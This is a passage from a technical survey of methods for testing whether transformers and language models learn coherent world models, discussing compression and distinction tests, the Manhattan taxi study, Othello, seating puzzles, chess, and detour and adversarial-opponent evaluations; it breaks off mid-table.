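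Errors can even concentrate on a single token. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that the usual worry about accumulating errors assumes that training has produced an accurate next-token predictor. Their counterexample is a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading from a central node. The prompt lists all the connections and names a goal at the end of one arm, and the model must write the path from the centre to the goal.

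During training, the network receives the correct earlier nodes whenever it predicts the next one, a method called teacher forcing. After the first step, only one connection leads onward, so the network can predict every later node correctly without considering the goal. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains that these easy predictions leave too little training signal for the hard one, the choice of arm. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *The Belief State Transformer* with 8 million examples per type of graph, and ordinary transformers did no better than picking an arm at random.

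Suppose there are two arms and each path has 20 nodes, including the centre. A network that picks an arm at random gets 18 of the 19 remaining nodes right every time and the other right half the time. Its exact-match accuracy is 97.4 per cent and every step follows a real connection, but half its paths end in the wrong place. Its perplexity is only 1.04, compared with 1 for a perfect predictor.

### What log-loss adds

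Log-loss takes account of all the probabilities a model assigns, and on the line walk it separates models that track position from models that track nothing, which the next-token test fails to do. The best predictor that ignores the history has a log-loss of 1.577 bits, and the best one that uses the position has 1.405 bits. Readers can judge a model's log-loss if the evaluator reports these two limits beside it. Evaluators can do this whenever they know how the sequences were generated, but for human games the lower limit is unknown.

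A model with worse perplexity can still make fewer illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity trained one model on 2 million random chess games and another on 10 million. The second had a slightly worse perplexity, 5.76 against 5.71, but made illegal moves only a sixth as often. The perplexity gap was larger between two models trained on human games from Lichess. The model with ordinary next-token training had a perplexity of 2.16 and made legal moves 99.85 per cent of the time. The model trained to spread its probability over all legal moves had a perplexity of 5.92 and made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time.

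Two models can also have the same log-loss and differ in what they have learned. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained networks on artificial text for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. Once the networks were close to that minimum, the researchers tested them on new tasks, such as classifying a hidden property of the sentence. Performance on these tasks kept improving after the loss had stopped falling, and larger networks did better than smaller ones with nearly the same loss. The networks learned to fill in missing words rather than predict the next one, and real text is too complex to train this close to the minimum. The result still shows that the loss does not determine how useful a network's internal representations are.

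### Belief states and the case for next-token training

A model is still rewarded for tracking the state, because it has to predict well at every later position as well as the current one. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random bit comes next. An observer who sees "10" cannot tell whether the 0 was the random bit or the start of the pattern. In both cases, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

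If the next token is 0, however, the two histories require different predictions. After "010" the next token must be 0, and after "100" it must be 1. A predictor that treated "01" and "10" as the same would have no extra loss on the next token but would have higher loss on the one after it. Training to reduce log-loss at all positions therefore favours distinguishing the two histories.

A belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states. More generally, it is any summary of the past that predicts the entire future as well as the full history does. In chess and Othello, the moves completely determine the position, so the belief state is the position.

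Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers learn belief states, using a source that repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. The source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. The researchers fitted a linear map from the trained network's activations to the belief states. Distances between the mapped activations closely matched distances between the true belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$) and matched differences in next-token probabilities much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). So the network had kept distinctions that it did not need to predict the next token. The experiments used sources with only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and did not show how the network used these distinctions.

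The belief states could be recovered only from all the layers together, not from the last layer alone. Hu and colleagues explain how this can happen, using a source that produces either "ACA" or "BCB". The second letter is always C, so the network's final activations can be the same after A as after B without any loss of accuracy. To predict the third letter, the network can use attention to look back at the first. They conclude that even perfect next-token prediction does not guarantee a belief state in the final activations. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) restates the result and adds that a transformer does not need to compress its history into a summary, because it can always look back. The paper proposes an extra training objective that encourages this compression.

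The two findings are compatible. The network in the "ACA" example gets every sequence right, so the belief state's absence from the last layer reflects where the network stores information, not a failure to predict. An evaluator who examined only that layer could wrongly conclude that the network had lost track of the state.

The reply is strongest for a model whose log-loss is as low as possible on every sequence that can occur. Real models only come close to this on average, and the average gives little weight to rare distinctions. Suppose that confusing two Othello positions costs a model one bit in one game out of a thousand. With 60 moves per game, this adds less than 0.00002 bits per move to its average log-loss, so the mistake has almost no effect on training and an evaluator would not notice it in the score.

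## Testing whether the model treats equal states alike and different states differently

An average gives little weight to rare distinctions, so an evaluator has to test for them directly. Vafa and colleagues do this by choosing two histories and comparing the continuations that the model accepts after each. If both histories lead to the same state, the model should accept the same continuations. If they lead to different states, the accepted continuations should differ in the way the rules imply. The first comparison gives a sequence compression score, and the second gives sequence distinction scores.

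### Boundary precision and recall

Any two histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ have a model boundary, analogous to the true Myhill-Nerode boundary between two states. It contains the continuations that the model accepts after $s_1$ but, after $s_2$, rejects only at the last token.

Boundary recall is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after $s_1$ and rejects after $s_2$:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B_{\text{true}} \cap D_{\text{model}}|}{|B_{\text{true}}|}.$$

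Boundary precision is the share of the model's own boundary that is correct under the rules:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|B_{\text{model}} \cap D_{\text{true}}|}{|B_{\text{model}}|}.$$

Here $B_{\text{true}}$ is the true boundary and $B_{\text{model}}$ is the model's. $D_{\text{model}}$ is the set of continuations that the model accepts after $s_1$ but rejects after $s_2$, and $D_{\text{true}}$ is the set of continuations that are valid after $s_1$ but invalid after $s_2$.

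For example, on the Connect-4 board with two columns and three rows, the true boundary from the history "1" to the history "2" has ten sequences, each ending with the third disc in column 2.

Testing a single pair of histories in only one order can give a misleading score. Suppose a model counts the discs in column 2 correctly but always accepts a move in column 1. It accepts all ten sequences after "1" and rejects them after "2", so its recall is 100 per cent. Over the five moves that remain in the game, the model's boundary contains the same ten sequences, so its precision is also 100 per cent. If the evaluator swaps the two histories, however, the boundary sequences end in column 1. The model accepts these after both histories, so its recall drops to zero.

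A second model counts both columns correctly but treats a column as full when it holds two discs. Its boundary from "1" to "2" contains 2-2, 1-2-2 and 2-1-2. Under the true rules, all three are valid from both states, so the model's precision is zero. It also rejects the ten true boundary sequences after both histories, so its recall is zero. This model never makes an invalid move and does distinguish the two states, but it does so using the wrong sequences.

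### Running the tests

Vafa and colleagues measured compression on the taxi data as follows:

1. Pick a state (a current intersection and a destination) at random.
2. Pick a route length, then walk backwards at random from the current intersection to find two different routes of that length that end there.
3. Sample 30 complete continuations from the model after the first history, using only tokens with a probability above 0.01.
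4. Run each continuation through the model after the second history, and check that every token again has a probability above 0.01.
5. Score the pair 0 if any token fails this check and 1 if none does, then average over pairs and states.

The true boundary between a state and itself is empty, so any sequence in the model's boundary is an error. Precision is therefore 0 if the model's boundary contains even one sequence, and Vafa and colleagues set it to 1 if the boundary is empty. Recall is undefined because the true boundary contains no sequences to recover.

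The procedure for distinction is different:

1. Pick two different states at random, and a history that leads to each.
2. Use the map to list the true boundary sequences of up to five tokens.
3. For recall, count how many of these the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second.
4. For precision, sample 30 continuations from the model after the first history. Cut each one that the model rejects after the second history at the first rejected token, and check on the map that the result really distinguishes the states.
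5. Average over 1,000 pairs of states.

Looking more than five tokens ahead changed the results little. In both tests, Vafa and colleagues used only histories in which the model gave every token a probability above the threshold, which excluded routes the model already treated as invalid.

The uniform guesser from cumulative Connect-4 shows why an evaluator needs both tests. It accepts every continuation after every history, so its boundary is always empty. Its compression score is a perfect 1.00 because it treats all histories alike, including those that lead to the same state. Its distinction recall is zero for the same reason, and its distinction precision is undefined because it never distinguishes any states. A high compression score is therefore not evidence that a model has learned its domain unless recall is also high. The taxi study found the opposite case, a model that distinguished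 different states almost perfectly but often failed to treat equal ones alike.

### The Manhattan taxi study

The study started from about 15 million New York taxi rides recorded between January and March 2014. Removing duplicates and rides outside Manhattan left 3.4 million. The records give only the places where each ride began and ended, so Vafa and colleagues had to construct the turns in between. They did this in three ways, which gave three training sets:

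- The shortest-path set has 2.9 million sequences (120 million tokens), each following the shortest route for a recorded ride.
- The noisy shortest-path set has 31 million sequences (1.7 billion tokens). To imitate traffic, the researchers made 50 versions of the map with random extra distance on each street and found the shortest routes on each version.
- The random-walk set has 91 million sequences (4.7 billion tokens). Each walk starts at a random intersection, takes between 3 and 100 random turns and names the place where it ends as its destination.

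No origin-destination pair appeared in both the training and test data. The researchers trained transformers of two sizes on each set, using the GPT-2 architecture, and analysed the one that predicted held-out data better. This was a model with 12 layers and 89.3 million parameters for the shortest paths, and one with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters for the other two sets.

When Vafa and colleagues gave the shortest-path model new pairs of origin and destination, it found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time. In 94 per cent of cases, the noisy shortest-path model found a route that was shortest on one of the 50 altered maps.

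The table gives the main results. The probe is a linear classifier that predicts the current intersection from the network's last layer.

| Model | Next-token test | Probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
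| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The standard errors are 0.02 or less, so chance cannot explain the large gaps. All three trained models have the same next-token score to two decimal places, but their compression scores differ by up to a factor of ten. The untrained network is again a poor baseline. Guessing uniformly among the eight compass directions would score 1.00 for compression, twice the best trained model's score.

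A low score is more serious if a perfect predictor of the training data would score high. A model that has learned the one shortest route from any corner to any destination accepts only that route, so it can match at most one sequence in the true boundary. Its recall is low even though it has learned everything it could from the data. The recall of 0.20 is therefore partly due to training on efficient drivers. That doesn't explain the compression score of 0.10. The shortest remaining route depends only on the current corner and the destination, so the same ideal model would score 1.00 for compression.

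For the noisy routes, a low compression score is only partly evidence of a flaw in the model. The turns a driver has already taken give information about which of the 50 maps is in use. Even a perfect predictor would therefore sometimes assign different probabilities to the next turns after two histories that lead to the same state, although the same turns would be valid.

The random-walk model is the most informative case. An ideal predictor of random walks would give the same probabilities after any two histories of the same length that lead to the same state, so the data do not explain the model's score of 0.50. Beckmann and colleagues later found that the model has an accurate internal map, so an inaccurate map does not explain its failures either.

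The distinction test rarely checks whether the model can tell apart neighbouring intersections, or two states at the same intersection with different destinations, because it samples pairs of states at random. Only one random pair in 4,580 shares an intersection, and most pairs are far apart. An evaluator who cares about these confusions would need to sample such pairs deliberately.

### Long continuations, the threshold and the number of samples

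Vafa and colleagues also measured how compression depends on the length of the continuations. The random-walk model scores 100 per cent with one-token continuations but only 50 per cent with full ones. An evaluator who compared only the next tokens after pairs of equivalent histories would have missed every failure.

Part of this drop comes from the all-or-nothing scoring. If each of the 30 continuations has 40 tokens, a pair has to pass 1,200 checks. If failures were independent, one failure in about 1,700 checks would make half the pairs fail. A score of 0.50 is therefore compatible with a model that passes more than 99.9 per cent of token checks, and doesn't mean that the model confuses half the corners of Manhattan. Reporting the share of individual tokens that fail, alongside the share of pairs, would help readers tell rare errors from widespread ones.

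The threshold matters even more. Vafa and colleagues repeated the tests with other thresholds on a smaller sample, so the figures for the 0.01 threshold differ slightly from those in the main results.

| Threshold | Shortest paths: compression | Shortest paths: recall | Random walks: compression | Random walks: precision | Random walks: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
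| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At the lowest threshold, the random-walk model behaves much like the uniform guesser. It accepts so many turns that it rarely treats two histories differently, and its recall falls sharply. At the highest threshold, it rejects many valid but unlikely turns, such as a turn away from the destination.

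Vafa and colleagues conclude that every model has an incoherent world model at every threshold. This is fair for the shortest-path model, whose recall never exceeds 0.29. It seems too strong for the random-walk model, which scores 0.79, 1.00 and 0.97 at a threshold of 0.0001. Those scores are imperfect but far better than the headline figure of 0.50. Vafa and colleagues also tried accepting the few most probable tokens, or the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a given total, and the random-walk model's compression then ranged from 0.16 to 0.73. No threshold is the natural choice, so a report should give all three scores at several thresholds.

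The number of samples affects the scores too. Sampling 30 continuations cannot prove that two histories have the same continuations, because the 31st might reveal a difference. If 10 per cent of the continuations sampled after the first history would fail after the second, the test has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 1 per cent would fail, the chance is 26 per cent. The compression score is therefore an upper bound, and more samples can only lower it. For the shortest-path model it was 0.14 with 10 samples, 0.12 with 20 and 0.10 with 30. Two models' scores are comparable only if both were tested with the same number of samples.

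Sampling makes a model look better than it is, while a threshold that accepts some valid tokens and rejects others can make it look worse.

### Othello

Vafa and colleagues also ran the tests on Li and colleagues' two Othello networks, one trained on championship games and one on random legal games. For the compression test, they simulated 1,000 random games, picked a board that at least two of the games reached, and compared the model's continuations after two of the move sequences that led to it. For the distinction test, they compared boards from games of equal length.

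| Model | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic result shows that a transformer can score almost perfectly on all three measures, so the low scores elsewhere are not inevitable for this kind of network. However, the compression test is narrower in Othello than in Manhattan, because random games soon diverge and the boards that two of 1,000 games share come mostly from the first few moves. The score of 0.98 therefore shows little about positions late in the game, when many more discs have changed colour.

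The championship network's score of 0.00 could have several causes. Expert players avoid most legal moves, so the network may give a legal but weak move a probability just above 0.01 after one history and just below it after another. The histories also came from random games, which are very unlike the network's training data. The score shows that the network's predictions depend heavily on move order, but not whether the network represents the disc positions correctly.

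Both networks look good if the evaluator reports accuracy, but their error rates differ greatly. In Li and colleagues' own test, the championship network made illegal moves more than 500 times as often as the synthetic one. Vafa and colleagues are therefore only partly right that the existing measures show the two networks performing similarly and miss the difference that the new tests reveal.

### Seating puzzles and chess positions

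The same tests can work on a language model with no special training on the domain. Vafa and colleagues used puzzles in which three people sit in three seats, and statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1" narrow down who sits where. The state is the set of arrangements that fit all the statements so far. A new statement is valid if it fits at least one of those arrangements.

For example, "A is in seat 2" and "B is two seats away from C" lead to the same state because both leave only the arrangements BAC and CAB. After either statement, "B is in seat 1" is valid and "A is in seat 1" is not.

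The researchers couldn't access these models' token probabilities, so they asked each model whether a statement was possible and let it reason in writing before answering. They tested five continuations per pair of histories and averaged over 100 samples. For distinction, they measured only recall, because finding each model's own boundary would have taken too many queries. Task accuracy is the share of puzzles the model solved when the statements allowed only one arrangement.

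| Model | Task accuracy | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

The paper's text says every compression score is below 0.40, but its table gives 0.53 for the larger Qwen model. Even with this correction, no model comes close to a perfect score, not even GPT-4, which solved every complete puzzle.

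A model can get a low compression score here even if it answers most questions correctly. If it answers each question correctly with probability $a$ and its errors are independent, its answers to a pair of questions match with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$, and they must match for five pairs in a row. GPT-4's score of 0.21 corresponds to $a \approx 0.84$, so it could have judged about five statements out of six correctly. But the same value of $a$ predicts a distinction recall of $a^2 \approx 0.71$, and GPT-4 achieved only 0.56, so independent errors at a constant rate don't explain both results. GPT-4 seems to have had more trouble with the statements that distinguish states.

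These models date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Their scores show that a model can solve complete puzzles and still misjudge partial ones, but they don't show what current models can do.

Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, devised a related test for chess that also needs no token probabilities. They gave GPT-4o the moves of a game and asked it to write out the resulting position. They then sampled random sequences of legal moves from the written position and measured the share that were also legal from the true position. That share is a form of precision, and sampling from the true position instead gives a form of recall.

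Unlike counting the squares that differ, comparing continuations weights each error by its effect on the legal moves. If the written position is right except for a missing king, more than 98 per cent of the squares are correct, yet it is not a valid chess position. Comparing continuations also penalises a misplaced piece only slightly if it has little effect on the legal moves.

The test used 10,000 Lichess games in five groups, cut off at lengths between 5 and 50 moves. With four-move continuations, precision fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to 0.015 for the longest, while the model's chance of producing a legal next move stayed close to 1. The Manhattan test showed the same pattern, but here the score falls gradually as positions get worse instead of dropping to zero at the first disagreement.

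Testing long continuations this way takes many samples, because random sequences from a wrong position are rarely legal all the way through. Harang and colleagues therefore estimated the chance that each further move was legal, given that the earlier ones were, and multiplied these probabilities. In the simplest case, the number of samples needed then grows with the square of the length instead of exponentially. However, their result depends on the prompt, and a model might follow a game well but make mistakes when writing out the board.

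### Comparing training methods that reach the same next-token score

Once models reach 100 per cent on the next-token test, researchers can use the compression test instead to compare training methods. Teoh and colleagues trained four transformers on the random-walk data from Manhattan. The first, labelled GPT, had ordinary next-token training. The second used multi-token prediction (MTP), which also trains the network to predict each of the next several tokens separately. The third used joint multi-token prediction (JTP), in which the network receives the intervening tokens when it predicts the later ones. In this experiment, MTP and JTP predicted up to eight tokens beyond the next one.

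The fourth, NextLat, trains the transformer alongside a small second network. Given the transformer's final activations at one position and the next token, this network predicts the final activations at the next position. The extra training favours activations that contain everything needed to update them when the next token arrives. Teoh and colleagues prove that if both next-token and next-activation predictions were perfect, the final activations would be a belief state. The second network is needed only during training.

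| Training method | Next-token test | Valid routes | Compression | Effective latent rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 100% | 97.0% | 0.65 | 160.1 |
| MTP | 100% | 98.1% | 0.64 | 57.7 |
| JTP | 100% | 97.1% | 0.32 | 215.8 |
| NextLat | 100% | 98.7% | 0.71 | 52.7 |

The compression scores range from 0.32 to 0.71 among models that the next-token test cannot separate. The share of valid routes does not separate them well either. GPT and JTP differ by 0.1 percentage points on that measure, but GPT's compression score is twice JTP's.

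NextLat has the best score, but it leads ordinary training by only 0.06. The results table has no standard errors. If each score's standard error is similar to the 0.02 that Vafa and colleagues found for their random-walk model, the lead is about twice its own standard error. Longer training may have had a larger effect than the new method. Vafa and colleagues' transformer scored 0.50 after one pass through the data, while Teoh and colleagues' ordinary transformer scored 0.65 after six. Other settings may have differed too, but some of the failures of Vafa and colleagues' model probably came from stopping early.

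Effective latent rank measures how many directions the network's activations spread into. To calculate it, the researchers collect the final activations from many positions in a matrix and find its singular values, which measure the spread in each of a set of perpendicular directions. If $p_i$ is the $i$-th singular value divided by the sum of them all, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

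Ten equal singular values give an effective rank of 10. Two singular values with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4, because almost all the spread is in one direction. Teoh and colleagues treat a low effective rank as a sign of a compact world model, since a city map should not need many dimensions.

Their own results show that rank is a poor substitute for the compression test. MTP reduces the rank from 160.1 to 57.7 but leaves the compression score practically unchanged. A network can also easily have a low rank without learning anything. If its activations were nearly the same after every history, its rank would be close to 1.

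Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, used the shortest-path data instead. They argue that multi-token prediction brings together histories with the same future, which should help compression but can also create false connections. They demonstrated such a false connection with a small linear model and two paths, A–C–E and B–D–E. Because C and D both lead to E, training the model to predict two steps ahead strengthened a connection from A to D that never occurs in the data.

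The proposed remedy, latent semantic enhancement (LSE), adds two objectives. The network's internal prediction for a later position has to match the activations it produces there after seeing the true intermediate tokens. The prediction also has to match the network's representation of the token that comes next. The numbers 4 and 8 below are how many tokens the network learned to predict.

| Training method | Valid routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
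|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 99.3% | 0.108 | 0.357 | 0.210 |
| 4 tokens | 99.7% | 0.119 | 0.298 | 0.195 |
| 8 tokens | 99.5% | 0.114 | 0.293 | 0.182 |
| 4 tokens with LSE | 99.7% | 0.135 | 0.327 | 0.213 |
| 8 tokens with LSE | 99.8% | 0.143 | 0.285 | 0.201 |

The first row closely reproduces Vafa and colleagues' scores for the shortest-path model (0.10, 0.35 and 0.20). The other rows show why it is risky to report compression alone. Predicting eight tokens with LSE makes the model slightly better at recognizing equal states, raising compression from 0.108 to 0.143, but it lowers distinction precision by more, from 0.357 to 0.285, so the model is worse at separating different states. Predicting four tokens with LSE is a better compromise, but every version still fails the compression test for more than 85 per cent of pairs.

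Zhong and colleagues also measured how similar the network's final activations were after two routes to the same state. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, rose from 0.69 to 0.85 between the first row and the last. Compression improved very little between those rows, which suggests that similar activations do not guarantee similar decisions about which turns to accept.

### Replacing the cutoff with a graded comparison

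The threshold counts a probability of 0.011 as acceptance and 0.009 as rejection. If a valid turn has these probabilities after two equivalent histories, the pair fails, even though the model behaves almost identically. A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.02 passes despite the large difference in the model's behavior.

In *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models*, Laufer and Kleinberg replace the yes-or-no decision with two measures of how far apart the model's probabilities are. A model $(\epsilon, \delta)$-matches an automaton if it meets two conditions. After any two histories that lead to the same state, its behaviour may differ by at most $\epsilon$. After histories that lead to different states, the probability it gives to the continuations that separate those states must differ by at least $\delta$. (Here $\delta$ is a number, not the automaton's transition rule.) They call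 their measure for the second condition Myhill-Nerode Divergence, and they tested the approach on transformers trained on artificial languages.

This still tests both compression and distinction. The uniform guesser meets the first condition with $\epsilon = 0$ and fails the second for any positive $\delta$. Small differences around an arbitrary cutoff no longer decide the result, but the evaluator still has to judge what values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are good enough. A graded comparison is also more sensitive to habits in the data. On the noisy taxi routes, a model may predict better by assigning different probabilities after equivalent histories, and a measure of divergence would count this against it.

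### Testing without a complete automaton

Both tests, as Vafa and colleagues define them, require a known automaton, so they do not work in scientific fields where the rules are unknown. The researchers name this as the tests' main limitation.

The compression test requires less knowledge of the domain than the distinction test. An evaluator only needs to know that two histories lead to the same state, and may know this without knowing all the rules. For example, if two events are independent, their order cannot matter. For the distinction test, the evaluator has to know which continuations are valid from one state but not the other.

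Symmetry is one source of pairs of equal states. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tests how language models evaluate chess positions. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board by 90 degrees does not change who is winning. A model should therefore give both versions the same value, and the consistency error is the average squared difference between its answers. Calculating this error does not require knowing the correct value of either position. For rotated boards, the error messages listed kings on squares they did not occupy, so the failure seems to have begun in reading the position rather than in judging it.

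A consistency test checks only whether the model treats equal positions alike. A model that gave every position the same value would have no consistency error, just as a model that guesses uniformly has perfect compression. The evaluator also needs some positions that are known to differ, to check whether the model distinguishes them.

*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) brings both sides into a single calculation for ordinary text. The intent behind a request takes the place of the state, and different wordings of the request take the place of different histories. If $I$ is the intent and $v$ is a numerical value for the model's response, the variance of the responses splits into two parts:

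$$\text{Var}(v) = \text{Var}(E[v \mid I]) + E[\text{Var}(v \mid I)].$$

The first part measures how much the average response changes with the intent, and the second measures how much responses vary when the intent stays the same. A model that understands requests should have a large first part and a small second one. If a model gave the same answer to every request, both parts would be zero, so it could not pass. The method replaces the automaton with human judgments about which prompts share an intent, and it needs a sensible way to turn each response into a number.

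An evaluator can also test for distinction without an automaton, using records of what happened after different actions. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) applies this idea to models that predict how a web page will change when a program clicks or types something. The researchers collected 7,730 cases in which recorded sessions took different actions from the same page. In each case, the model predicts the result of one action. A second language model then compares the prediction with two real pages, one produced by that action and one by another, and judges which it matches. The prediction counts as correct if the judge picks the right page, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

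The paper also uses this test as a training objective. Training a language model on this objective raised its score from 62.86 to 80.80 per cent. Training the same starting model on the same data to reproduce the structure of the whole next page lowered its score to 47.77 per cent. Most of a page usually stays the same after a click, so a model can reproduce nearly all of it and leave out the one change that matters. As in Connect-4, a score that counts everything equally can miss the only part that depends on the state.

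The specially trained model still did better when the researchers changed the judge, with scores of 81.26 per cent under GPT-4o and 79.31 per cent under Llama 3.1. The judges could still make the same mistakes, and the data include only alternatives tried in earlier sessions. The test also doesn't check for compression, that is, whether the model makes the same prediction when a user reaches the same page by two different routes.

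## Forcing the model off its usual paths

An evaluator can also let a model generate a whole route or game, interfere along the way, and count how often the model breaks the rules. This puts the model in situations it would not have reached on its own, where tracking the state helps more than relying on patterns learned from typical sequences.

### Detours

Vafa and colleagues tested how their taxi models coped with detours. They gave each model a new origin and destination and let it choose its most probable turn at every step. With a set probability, they replaced that turn. In a random detour the replacement was any valid turn, and in an adversarial detour it was the valid turn the model ranked lowest. They ensured that each detour left a valid route to the destination of fewer than 100 turns. They did the same with the two Othello networks, replacing moves instead of turns. The table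 gives the share of routes or games that were valid from start to finish.

| Model | No detours | 1% random | 10% random | 50% random | 50% adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Taxi, noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Othello, championship games | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
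| Othello, synthetic games | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

A detour rate of 1 per cent sounds mild, and for most routes it is. Shortest-path sequences average about 40 tokens, so about two-thirds of routes would have no detour at all. The model completed 69 per cent of routes, which is about what we would expect if a single wrong turn nearly always ruined the trip. The noisy shortest-path model fits the same explanation. Its sequences average 55 tokens, so about 58 per cent of routes would escape a detour, and it completed 52 per cent with random detours and 64 per cent with adversarial ones. (The standard errors are about 0.05.)

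The random-walk model is far more robust. It failed often only when the researchers replaced three-quarters of its turns. At that rate, 74 per cent of its routes were valid with random detours and 51 per cent with adversarial ones.

Vafa and colleagues see these results as support for their compression and distinction scores, because the model with the best scores also handles detours best. Yet even that model, which was trained on random walks, failed the compression test for half of all pairs. A model can fail this test and still drive well because the test also covers unlikely turns, while a detour test checks only the model's first choice.

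The championship Othello network's perfect score without detours should be read with caution. In the original next-token test, the network made an illegal move about 5 per cent of the time. If those errors were spread evenly, only about 4 per cent of 60-move games would be entirely legal. The network probably did better here because always playing its most probable move kept it close to its training games. This greedy play also produces the same game every time from an empty board, so unless the researchers varied the opening, the score of 1.00 is based on a single game.

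### Rebuilding the map from a model's routes

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map that each model's routes imply. They picked 6,400 pairs of origin and destination at random and sampled one route for each. An algorithm then built a map from these routes. It kept Manhattan's real intersections in their real places but began with no streets, and it processed each route as follows:

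1. Start at the origin and read the next direction.
2. If the new map has a street leaving this intersection in that direction, follow it.
3. If not, and the intersection already has the maximum number of streets, abandon the route.
4. Otherwise, if the real map has a street in that direction, add it and follow it.
5. If the real map has no such street, add a false one to a nearby intersection, choosing the one that lets the route continue for the most steps.
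6. At the end of the route, count it as a failure if it has not reached the destination.

Each intersection could have only one outgoing street in each direction. The researchers tried limits of four to eight outgoing streets per intersection and half a mile to a mile per street. No intersection on the real map has more than four outgoing streets.

The algorithm favours the model, since it adds a false street only when no real one fits. Even so, some routes cannot all fit on one map. For example, if a model gives "east, end" as the route for two trips that start at the same corner but have different destinations, the street heading east from that corner would have to lead to both places.

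The map built from the random-walk model's routes has streets that leave an intersection to the north-west but lead east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, the researchers took valid routes and changed a direction in some of them, so that the share of invalid routes matched the model's. The map built from these routes was much closer to the real one. The researchers concluded that occasional mistakes in using a correct map do not explain the transformer's routes.

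The control matches the share of bad routes but not necessarily the number of errors in each. If only one direction in a route is wrong, adding one false street is usually enough to make the route possible. A transformer that loses track of its position may make several errors in a row, and each could add another false street. The control therefore rules out isolated errors as the explanation for the false streets, but the transformer could still have a good map and sometimes lose track of its position. The drawing shows which streets would make the routes possible, and these may differ from the streets the network represents internally.

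The share of valid routes also fell when the researchers drew endpoints at random from the whole of Manhattan. It dropped from above 95 per cent to 75 per cent for the shortest-path model, 65 per cent for the noisy shortest-path model and 80 per cent for the random-walk model. An evaluator can run this check without building a map or forcing a detour. The researchers got similarly strange maps when they drew trips from the training distribution, so the strange maps do not depend on the random endpoints.

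### Playing chess against the model

Random detours may miss a model's weak points, so Balogh and Jelasity searched for those points. In their chess experiments, an opponent plays white and the model plays black. The model always chooses its most probable move. The opponent makes only legal moves, and it wins if the model replies with an illegal move or wrongly ends the game.

Let $V(s)$ be the set of legal moves after the sequence $s$. On each turn, the opponent chooses

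$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in V(s)} f(s, a),$$

where $f$ scores how promising each move is as an attack. Balogh and Jelasity compared five opponents, each with a different way of choosing:

- The illegal-move oracle looks one move ahead and picks the move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. Its score is $f(s,a) = \max_{b \notin V(sa)} m(b \mid sa)$.
- The board-state oracle picks the move after which a probe of the network's activations is worst at reading the board.
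- The adversarial-detour opponent picks the legal move that the model considers least likely, as in the taxi test.
- The random opponent picks any legal move.
- The self-play opponent picks the legal move that the model considers most likely, so the model in effect plays itself with white's illegal moves corrected.

They trained 24 models, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Two of the objectives were ordinary next-token prediction and spreading probability evenly over all legal moves. The other two were the same objectives with a board-state probe trained together with the network. Each model played from 1,000 different ten-move openings taken from its own training games.

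The table omits the models with the probe because adding it made little difference. "Next token" means ordinary training, and "even spread" means training on all legal moves. The last column is for a variant of the illegal-move oracle that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies instead of using only the largest.

| Training games | Objective | Legal moves in ordinary games | Games lost to an error: random opponent | Games lost to an error: illegal-move oracle |
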